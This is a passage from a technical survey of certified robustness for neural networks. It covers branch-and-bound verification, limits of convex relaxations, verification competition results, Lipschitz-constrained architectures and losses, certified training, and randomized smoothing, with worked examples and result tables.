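Once a case has no undecided neurons left, the network is linear there and the bound is exact. With s undecided neurons there are at most 2ˢ such cases. For s = 50 that is about 10¹⁵, so the method is practical only if most cases finish after a few splits.

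The number of undecided neurons depends on the size of the ball, the function the network computes, and how the network is written. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons while computing the same function. In the 2026 competition, the best verifiers settled all 120 problems in a set built with this tool. A simple program that runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching, settled 52 of them.

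### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

One way to tighten the bound before splitting is to improve the relaxation. Salman and colleagues proved that all methods that relax each activation separately share a limit, which for ReLU networks is the bound from the full set of triangles. Solving the dual problem doesn't get past this limit either. They computed this best bound on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time.

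The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The figures concern robust error, the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies or would misclassify after some allowed change. The radius is the most that any one pixel can change.

| Training and radius | Attack: at least | Exact solver | Best triangle bound: at most | Fast bound: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
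| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Against attacks, 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| With the relaxation, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

The exact solver, a mixed-integer program, was limited to an hour per image, and it gives a range where it ran out of time. For the network trained against attacks, it proved a robust error of at most 34.37%. At least 27 percentage points of the best triangle bound are therefore looseness, and the fast bound wasn't much worse than the best triangle bound. The third network's gap is small because it was trained to make the relaxation tight.

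Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the distances at which an attack succeeded. On ten digit images, the attack distances were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii for networks trained normally or against attacks. Part of that gap may come from weak attacks, so the comparison with the exact solver is stronger evidence for the barrier.

### Relating neurons to each other

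The two-ReLU network also shows what the triangles leave out. The first ReLU always receives a larger input than the second, and ReLU never decreases, so r₁ ≥ r₂. Adding this inequality to the linear program raises the bound from −0.05 to the exact 0.2 without any split. An inequality that every real behaviour satisfies, but that removes part of the relaxed set, is called a cutting plane. (This one compares two neurons at the same input, which is valid. The faulty version of LipSDP compared their changes between two inputs.)

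Multi-neuron relaxations are meant to capture all such relations within a group of neurons. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes them as computing the smallest convex set around the joint inputs and outputs of several neurons in a layer. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time, by treating each neuron as a function of all its inputs instead of only their weighted sum. Its fast propagation algorithm outperformed the best possible verifier based on the triangle relaxation.

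Even perfect relations within each layer don't always give a tight bound. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with two hidden neurons, whose outputs u₁ and u₂ feed into the score |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1), and the true minimum score is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), where the score is 0, so a method that relaxes one layer at a time can't prove a bound above 0. Splitting on whether each neuron is active gives the correct bound of 1.

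Mao and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of layers together doesn't remove the problem. The problem also affects networks with tanh or sigmoid activations. A multi-neuron method can still be exact if it first divides the inputs into suitable pieces or adds suitable neurons to the network. Splitting would therefore remain useful even if someone found a better relaxation.

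Semidefinite relaxations also aren't subject to the limit that Salman and colleagues proved. They express a ReLU through r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0, then relax the products of variables, including products of different neurons. Salman and colleagues saw no clear way to extend this to other operations such as max pooling. The methods listed for the 13 tools in the 2026 competition don't include semidefinite programming, so it doesn't seem to have become a practical alternative.

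Cutting planes have worked better. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on a graphics processor and combines them with linear bound propagation and branch and bound. A related technique removes parts of the input region where the property is already proven. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), this can more than halve the running time when α,β-CROWN verifies the stability of neural controllers.

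### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of them, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. It left 208 undecided and got one wrong. It settled every problem in 13 of the sets. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 settled and no penalties.

The 94% is somewhat flattering, because almost a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. Its results on some other sets were:

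| Networks | Parameters | Seconds allowed per problem | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 1,200 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA, small images | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
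| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size alone doesn't determine difficulty. The largest network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet all its problems were settled. However, some of those problems allow changes to only one pixel, and the time limit was longer. The transformers contain softmax and products of variables, which are harder to enclose tightly between straight lines than a ReLU.

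Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties. That result needs an independent check. ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results on other sets, and a false proof on this one would probably go unnoticed because the designers had removed the transformer problems where an attack succeeded.

The tools have improved greatly on the collision-avoidance networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of these 45 networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems in the set. PyRAT, one of the three, took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 problems, excluding start-up time.

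In the competition, the program that used only CROWN, α-CROWN and an attack proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. This count understates what simple methods can do, because the program ran without a graphics processor and some sets exclude problems that plain CROWN can solve. On a set of malware classifiers, the simpler program proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

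Even with longer time limits, some cases stay unresolved. For one set of problems, the organisers had first run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These networks were trained to be easy to certify, but 2,994 of the 60,000 runs still ended without an answer, after using about 35 days of computing between them.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

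Branch and bound needs no knowledge of how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge can make proofs shorter. They got it through mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from the weights which algorithm a network has learned.

The experiment used 151 small transformers trained to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention layer, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copies the number that gets the most. The aim was to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

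The longest proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy. A shorter one uses the structure of attention to show that if the network is correct on certain simplified sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be correct on the original sequence. This makes the number of cases grow with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs avoid checking all these combinations by taking worst cases separately. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

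| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Separate worst cases, with averages moved | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Separate worst cases, without that step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first shortening reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers certified accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next reduces the computation by a factor of only 16 and lowers certified accuracy by another 25 points.

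The last two rows differ in how they bound a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately is sound, but the two minima may occur at different values of y, which can make the bound loose. If g depends mostly on y, one can first move its average over z into f, so that most of the dependence on y is in one term. This doubles the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

The tightness of the bound also depends on how well the interpretation fits the network. Some proofs treat the attention scores as if they depended only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same kind and length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for networks whose attention scores were closer to this pattern.

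Each weight matrix contains small deviations that the interpretation doesn't explain. The main obstacle, as with the product bound, is that if a proof assumes these deviations combine in the worst possible way, its error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the certificate is vacuous. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

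*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later studies that use compact proofs, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It treats the method mainly as a test of explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight bound with a short proof. There is still little evidence that the method can certify large models, as the measurements above come from one-layer networks on a toy task.

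### When more computation is worth buying

More computation can help only with inputs that are robust but not yet certified. Running an attack first removes many of the non-robust inputs with little compute. In the CORA set, 127 of the 180 properties were false, so more computation could not have proved them.

The gap between the attack's result and the certificate limits how much a better verifier can improve the certificate. For the network that Salman and colleagues trained with the relaxation, the fast bound on robust error was 18.32% and the attack found 13.39%, so even a perfect verifier could improve the certificate by at most five points. For the network trained against attacks, the gap was 55 points. The best triangle bound closed 10 of those points, and the exact solver closed 37. On such a network, splitting is a better use of time than perfecting a single-neuron relaxation.

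How often one needs a certificate also matters. A Lipschitz bound takes time to compute, but only once, and each new input then requires little more than a division. Branch and bound starts again for every input, which is usually too slow for a classifier that must certify each prediction as it runs. If engineers verify a collision-avoidance network once, before installing it, hours or even days per property may be reasonable.

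Enough cases can remain undecided to affect which model one should choose. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks, tested at a radius of 2/255, that differ mainly in width. The narrower one has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of the images undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The wider one has 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. The wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy, and settling more of its 1,433 undecided images could change the choice.

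## Training a network so that a cheap bound is tight

A verifier is given fixed weights, but whoever trains the network can choose weights that make even the product of the layer norms a nearly exact bound.

### Why looseness can be trained away

Many sets of weights compute the same function, and their product bounds differ. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first of two coordinates and the next layer halves it. Together they return the input unchanged, so L = 1. But the first layer has norm 2 and the second has norm 1, so the product bound is 2. If each layer instead leaves the input unchanged, the function is the same and the bound is 1.

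Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove a general version for linear networks that compute the identity. Among all weight matrices whose product is the identity, the ones with the smallest product bound are exactly the ones for which the bound is exact. Now suppose that training minimises

loss on the data + μ · L̂, with μ > 0.

Since L̂ = κL, training can lower the penalty by reducing either L or κ. Reducing L flattens the function and may reduce accuracy, while reducing κ need not change the function.

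In a ReLU network too, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by that number leaves the function unchanged, but it can make the product bound arbitrarily large. Kuang and colleagues lowered the product bound of a trained digit classifier from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by rescaling its neurons, while ECLipsE needed almost five minutes to reach 17.88. More than half of ECLipsE's improvement over the original product bound on this network was therefore due to badly scaled neurons.

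A penalty can tighten the bound only as far as the architecture allows, though. Our two-neuron network belongs to the family a·tanh(wx + c) − a·tanh(wx − c), with a, w and c positive. For every network in this family, the product bound is 2aw and the steepest slope is below aw, so κ stays above 2 however strong the penalty is.

### GloRo's extra class

GloRo builds the Lipschitz bound into the classifier. Leino and colleagues add an output called ⊥, meaning "abstain". If y is the leading class and L̂_yj bounds the slope of the score difference between y and a rival j, its score is

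z_⊥ = max over rivals j of (z_j + L̂_yj ε).

The prediction is certified at ε exactly when the leading score is above z_⊥. For the two-neuron network at x = 0, with class scores f and 0 and ε = 0.6, the product bound of 2 gives z_⊥ = 1.2. This exceeds the leading score of 1.023, so the classifier abstains. A bound of 1 would give z_⊥ = 0.6 and certify the answer "positive".

Training uses an ordinary classification loss over the enlarged set of classes. "Abstain" is never the correct label, so a correct prediction without a certificate still raises the loss. Gradient descent can reduce this loss by widening the margin, making the network less sensitive to its input, or tightening the bound, because z_⊥ depends on the weights through L̂.

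To save time, GloRo runs only a few steps of power iteration per training step, starting from the previous result. The resulting estimates may be too low, but this does no harm during training because only the finished network's bound has to be sound. The coding errors in GloRo's certifier mattered because they affected that final bound.

GloRo training produces global Lipschitz bounds several orders of magnitude smaller than those of normally trained networks. On MNIST, its bound of 2.3 is at most 1.21 times the true Lipschitz constant. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 6.9 seconds with GloRo, compared with 47.5 seconds with BCP, which trains with local Lipschitz bounds.

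### Layers that cannot stretch their input

One can also restrict every layer to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that L̂ = 1 before training starts. Dividing each weight matrix by its norm achieves this, but the bound can still be very loose. For example, if one layer shrinks only the second of two coordinates to a tenth and the next layer shrinks only the first to a tenth, each layer has norm 1, but their product has norm 0.1.

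Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They preserve the length of every vector, so they stretch no direction more than another, and their products are also orthogonal. But it is hard to keep a matrix orthogonal while gradient descent changes it.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, solve this with a formula called BRO. Take any matrix V with more rows than columns and linearly independent columns, and set

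W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

P is symmetric, and P² = P because the middle factors cancel. Therefore

WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I.

For V = (1, 2)ᵀ, the rows of W are (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), which are perpendicular and have length 1. Gradient descent can change V freely and W stays orthogonal. W is a reflection that reverses the directions spanned by V's columns and leaves the directions perpendicular to them unchanged. A single layer therefore can't perform a quarter turn in the plane, though two in a row can.

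For convolutions, Lai and colleagues use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around at the image's edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency. They then apply the formula to each matrix.

Some other constructions are only approximately orthogonal. SOC truncates an infinite series, so its layers can have a constant above 1. LOT uses an iterative method, which Lai and colleagues found can fail to produce an orthogonal layer even in 64-bit arithmetic. A certificate that assumes L̂ = 1 is unsound for such a layer, so Gram iteration is worth running on the finished weights.

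*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses no formula for W. It starts from an orthogonal W and multiplies it at each training step by exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A, which makes exp(A) orthogonal. For small steps it replaces exp(A) with I + A + A²/2, which takes less computation. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4, so the approximation can lengthen vectors slightly, which is the unsafe direction, but never shorten them. At the step sizes where it is used, the growth is at most about two parts in ten million per step. Once per epoch, *LipNeXt* resets W to the nearest orthogonal matrix.

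LipNeXt has no convolutions. The LipNeXt paper proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

### Why a 1-Lipschitz network can certify almost nothing

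With L̂ = 1 the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, but these constructions do not ensure a large margin. Dividing the two-neuron network's score by 2 gives a network with L̂ = 1 and, since f is already a score difference, a radius of 0.511 at x = 0. Dividing the score by 200 also gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions, but a certifier that uses L̂ = 1 then returns a radius of 0.0051. Even if the Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, the decision boundary may pass close to the data. Brau and colleagues conclude that a 1-Lipschitz network needs a training loss that accounts for the margin.

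The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class. Losch and colleagues point out that its scale is fixed, whereas a small Lipschitz constant compresses the scores. For a 1-Lipschitz network, a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.50 for an image at the decision boundary and 0.45 for an image that already has the required margin, so training puts almost as much weight on the second image as on the first.

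The simplest margin loss is max(0, √2 L̂ε − margin), which is zero once the image is certified at ε. A smoother version subtracts √2 L̂ε from the correct class's score, then divides all scores by a constant called the temperature before applying cross-entropy. Losch and colleagues set the temperature in proportion to L̂ε, so that the loss depends only on the differences between scores relative to L̂ε. On a 20-layer SOC network for Tiny-ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from 21.0% to 26.0% at radius 36/255 and from 7.5% to 15.5% at 108/255. The bound's measured tightness rose only from 81% to 84%, so most of the gain must have come from better margins.

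Lai and colleagues reduce the loss on images whose margins are already large, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the other images. On CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284. An earlier loss that rewards every margin without limit reached 0.275, with more unequal radii.

### A global constant is enough in principle

A global Lipschitz constant gives small radii when the network is steeper elsewhere than near the input. Leino and colleagues prove that this isn't inevitable. Suppose local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε.

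1. Any two of these points with different classes are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie in both certified balls and would need both classes.
2. Give every location the class of the nearest certified point.
3. With two classes, let g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest place where this class changes, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.

The function g has Lipschitz constant 1 and its size exceeds ε at every certified point, so its global constant certifies all the same points.

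The function 1.533 − |x| makes the same prediction as the two-neuron network at every input, and its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. Its certificate at x = 0 is 1.533, which is the true distance. For the original network, even using the exact constant gives a certificate of only 1.095 at that point.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find it and that the computed L̂ may still be loose.

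### Activations, capacity and clean accuracy

Even for a function as simple as |x|, a ReLU network can have a loose product bound. Writing |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) takes two weight matrices of norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the slope never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because at every input one of the two ReLUs is inactive and blocks half of the signal.

The MaxMin activation instead sorts its inputs in pairs, which reorders the values without discarding any. Given (x, −x)/√2, it returns (|x|, −|x|)/√2. Subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by √2 gives |x|, and every step has norm 1. Leino and colleagues found that MaxMin performed substantially better than ReLU.

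ReLU also works inside a suitable skip connection. In one dimension, a CPL layer can compute

x − 2 max(0, x) = −|x|.

The slope is 1 − 2s, where s is between 0 and 1, so it stays between −1 and 1. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with skip connections can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region. They know of no such result for functions with several outputs.

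A large enough network may be able to approximate a function but still fail to fit it in practice. In their earlier work, Hu and colleagues describe a network family that stopped improving after about a dozen blocks, still unable to fully fit the CIFAR-10 training images. They suspect that a little slack in each layer's bound compounds with depth and forces the network to be flatter than necessary.

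Lai and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Low complexity implies a lower bound on the margin loss, and they show that the complexity is at most L/τ times the average length of the inputs, where τ is the desired margin. CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 29, so for L = 1 and τ = 0.2 this upper bound is about 145, but the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. The theorem shows why a very small L must eventually increase the margin loss, but it doesn't establish a limit for networks at this scale, where the evidence for limited capacity is experimental.

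Training for larger margins also reduces clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Losch and colleagues varied a parameter that controls how strictly their loss penalizes images inside the margin. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 80% to 68% over the range they tried, while certified accuracy peaked at 61.9% partway through.

### What BRONet and LipNeXt certify

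BRONet combines BRO layers with the loss from Lai and colleagues. The table gives its results in percent, with Euclidean radii. The researchers added the generated images, which come from diffusion models, to the training data.

| Dataset | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
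| CIFAR-100 | none | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| ImageNet | none | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | 2 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |

In 2021, GloRo reached 58.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, and 77.0% clean accuracy. The type of layer seems to explain little of the progress since then. When Lai and colleagues trained similar networks with seven kinds of layer, adding generated images to the training data, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Convolutions whose norms are only penalised reached 78.1%. The generated images added 7.7 points to BRONet's result.

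The clean accuracy of Lipschitz-constrained networks is still well below that of unconstrained networks. An ordinary classifier that Hu and colleagues used to filter generated images reached 94% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on CIFAR-100. Its developers had pretrained it on 940 million images, so the Lipschitz constraint doesn't cause the whole difference.

LipNeXt extends the approach to networks with one to two billion parameters. It improves on earlier Lipschitz networks in clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet it raises certified accuracy by up to 8% at radius 1, about seven times the smallest radius in the table. Hu and colleagues also report that its accuracy keeps improving with size, whereas earlier designs levelled off. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains in low precision, so the soundness of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic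 of the whole pipeline.

Looseness explains only part of the gap between GloRo's clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls from 77.0% to 69.2% under attack at the same Euclidean radius of 36/255, so at least 7.8% of the images are fragile and no sound certificate could cover them. The attack fails to break another 10.8%, but the certificate doesn't cover them either. Leino and colleagues calculate that replacing L̂ with their lower bound on L would raise certified accuracy to about 64%, so even the exact constant could recover at most about 6 of these 10.8 points. The remaining images are either robust ones for which the global constant is too pessimistic or fragile ones that the attack failed to break, and we can't tell from these figures how many there are of each.

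Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be compared only at the same norm and radius. Brau and colleagues mention a CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy under attack, trained on 300 million generated images, but they don't state a norm or radius, so we can't conclude that BRONet, with 78.3% certified accuracy, is more robust.

### The product bound with a different activation

Kuang and colleagues keep the product bound and change the activation to suit it. Their "quadrature" activation replaces each neuron's input v by the pair (cos v, sin v). As v changes, this pair moves around a circle at speed 1, so the activation never shrinks a small change in any direction.

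It also removes the need for hidden biases, which the product bound ignores. For example, sin x + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, but a network that computes it with two sine neurons has a product bound of 2. Any sum of shifted sines with the same frequency equals A cos x + B sin x for some A and B. Here A = B = 0, so the bound is also 0.

The two-neuron network was built to imitate a cosine. A quadrature layer produces the cosine exactly, with A = 1 and B = 0. Its product bound is 1, which is also the cosine's true Lipschitz constant, so κ falls from 2.14 to 1. The certified radius at x = 0 rises from 0.511 to 1, compared with a true distance of π/2 ≈ 1.571.

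Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers under ten different limits on L̂, from 10 to 100. The quadrature network, with a penalty on its product bound, had the lowest training loss at the seven largest limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three smallest. At the limit of 100, the quadrature network's loss was 2.5 times lower than that of Sandwich, a layer design based on the LipSDP inequality.

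Those three limits may matter most for certification. If every image had the same loss and only one serious rival class, the best loss at a limit of 10 would correspond to a radius more than four times as large as the radius for the best loss at 100. The study reports no certified accuracies, and test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method. Its results are good evidence that training can make the product bound competitive for fitting data under a Lipschitz limit, but they don't yet show larger certificates.

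### When a looser bound trains better

Training on a tighter bound does not always give better results. GloRo outperforms BCP, even though BCP's local bounds are tighter. Among the relaxations used by verifiers, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes how training on interval bounds, the loosest kind, has repeatedly given better certified accuracy than training on tighter relaxations.

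The table gives their comparison for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages except τ, which measures how tight the interval bounds are. The radius limits the change to any one pixel value, and changing every value by 2/255 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 0.43, so the results aren't comparable with BRONet's. IBP trains on intervals for the whole ball, SABR on intervals for a small part of it, and COLT on a tighter relaxation. The COLT accuracies come from earlier work.

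| Training | Radius | Clean | τ | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

At the larger radius, interval training certifies more images than COLT despite its much lower clean accuracy. At the smaller radius, COLT certifies many more, so the paradox does not always hold.

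One explanation is that discontinuity and sensitivity make tighter bounds harder to optimise, as Jovanović and colleagues proposed in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022).

A single ReLU can show the discontinuity. Let the score be max(0, x + b), with x between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower line has slope 1 if the neuron's range is mostly positive and slope 0 if it is mostly negative. At b = −0.01 the lower bound is 0. At b = 0.01 it is −0.99, although the true minimum and the interval bound are 0 in both cases. A tiny training step can therefore change the objective abruptly, with no sign of the coming jump in the gradient.

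A bound is sensitive if small changes in the weights cause large, irregular changes in the bound. The upper edge of the triangle relaxation has slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper ends of the neuron's range. For a range from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope is ½. Shifting both ends up by only 0.01, to 0 and 0.02, doubles the slope to 1. In a deep network, many such slopes are multiplied together.

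Averaging the objective over small random changes to the weights reduces both problems. If b in the example has Gaussian noise of size 0.1, the average bound falls gradually, from −0.15 at b = −0.1 to −0.73 at b = 0.1. Balauca and colleagues developed this idea in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). They found that, with smoothing, training with tight relaxations could outperform interval-based training on the same architecture in many settings.

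Mao and colleagues look at what interval training does to the network. Their measure τ compares two boxes around the possible outputs: the smallest box that contains them all, and the box that interval propagation returns. For two linear layers and one output, with |W| meaning W with all its entries made positive,

τ = (sum of the entries of |W₂W₁|) / (sum of the entries of |W₂| |W₁|).

A value of 1 means interval propagation is exact, and a value near 0 means it is very loose. For a network with activations, the calculation also multiplies in the activation slopes at a given input. For the two-neuron network, this gives |s₁ − s₂| / (s₁ + s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the neurons' slopes. The value is 0 at x = 0, where the slopes cancel, and 0.87 at x = 1, where one neuron is almost flat.

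A linear network with random weights and 500 hidden neurons starts with a τ of about 0.056, and adding layers lowers τ exponentially. Interval training raised τ to as much as 0.98 in a small ReLU network, while training against attacks barely changed it.

Such tightness restricts the network, because τ = 1 rules out cancellation. All routes from a given input to a given output must have the same sign, unlike those in the two-neuron network. If two layers multiply to a d × d matrix with no zero entries, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely, or 199 of 10,000 when d = 100. This restriction helps explain the low clean accuracy of interval-trained networks.

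Certification doesn't need a τ that high if a more precise verifier does the final check. Mao and colleagues varied the share of the ball that SABR covers with intervals, on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, and certified the trained networks by branch and bound. Shrinking the share from the whole ball lowered τ, but clean and certified accuracy both rose until τ dropped below about 0.5. SABR's training objective is not a sound bound on the worst-case loss, because it leaves out part of the ball. As with GloRo's rough norm estimates, this affects only the quality of the network, not the soundness of the certificate, which the verifier computes separately.

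## Accepting a probabilistic guarantee: randomized smoothing and calibrated certificates

The certificates discussed so far are computed from the network's weights, and for large networks they are usually loose unless training has kept them tight. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network. It adds random noise to the input, which limits how fast the answer can change. Brau and colleagues note that the method takes a lot of computation and that its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

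### From a vote to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier and a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier's answer at x is the class that the base classifier returns most often after Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has changed every input value. Let p be the probability of that class. If p is above ½, the smoothed answer can't change within

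r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Agreement of 84.1% gives a radius of about σ, and 97.7% gives about 2σ.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that class comes up.
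3. Compute from the count a lower bound on p that is valid with probability at least 1 − α. Cohen and colleagues use α = 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above ½, put it into the formula and return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Take the two-neuron network as the base classifier. It answers "positive" between −1.533 and 1.533. At x = 0 with σ = 1, the noise stays inside that interval 87.5% of the time, which gives a radius of 1.14. The smoothed classifier actually changes its answer at 1.53. (The certificate is about the smoothed classifier. It guarantees nothing about the base classifier, although here the two have almost the same boundary.)

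The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. For any base classifier, the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is zero where p = ½ and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Dividing its value by 1/σ gives the radius.

Using p itself as the score gives a looser certificate. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that for σ = 1 the slope of p is at most √(2/π), or 0.80. That bound is sound but twice the best constant, which is 1/√(2π), or 0.40. The smaller constant holds because the slope in any direction is the average of the product of the noise in that direction and a number between 0 and 1. Even with 0.40, the radius could never exceed 1.26σ, because p stops at 1. At p = 0.99 it would be 1.22σ, while the formula with Φ⁻¹ gives 2.32σ. A single global constant usually loosens a bound in this way, since it must cover the steepest slope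 of p, and p is nearly flat where it is close to 1.

### Tight for a class of models, loose for one model

Cohen and colleagues call their radius tight in the sense that no formula using only p can certify a larger one. For any perturbation longer than the radius, they construct a base classifier with the same p whose smoothed prediction changes. This worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation, and for linear classifiers the radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

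The two-neuron network's 12.5% of "negative" votes come equally from the two ends of the interval, so it is not that worst case. A linear classifier with the same p gets all 12.5% from one side, so its boundary is only about 1.14 away. The formula has to give both classifiers the same radius, which is exact for the linear classifier and 25% too short for the network.

The attacks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* give some idea of how loose the certified radius is for a real network. On certified ImageNet photographs, they changed the smoothed classifier's answer within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the inputs and within twice the radius for 53%. So the radius is loose by less than a factor of 2 for about half the inputs, and we don't know how loose it is for the rest.

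### Adding the base network's Lipschitz constant

The worst-case linear classifier jumps from one class to the other at its boundary. A base network with bounded slope can't jump like this if smoothing averages its class probabilities instead of its final answers. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) replaces the jump with a ramp of slope L, the Lipschitz constant of the base network, and recomputes the worst case.

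In the plotted case of L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the formula lowers the Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(p) at p = ½ from 8.33 to 7.04, which increases a small certified radius by about 18%. The gain disappears as p approaches 1, so the method helps most with uncertain predictions.

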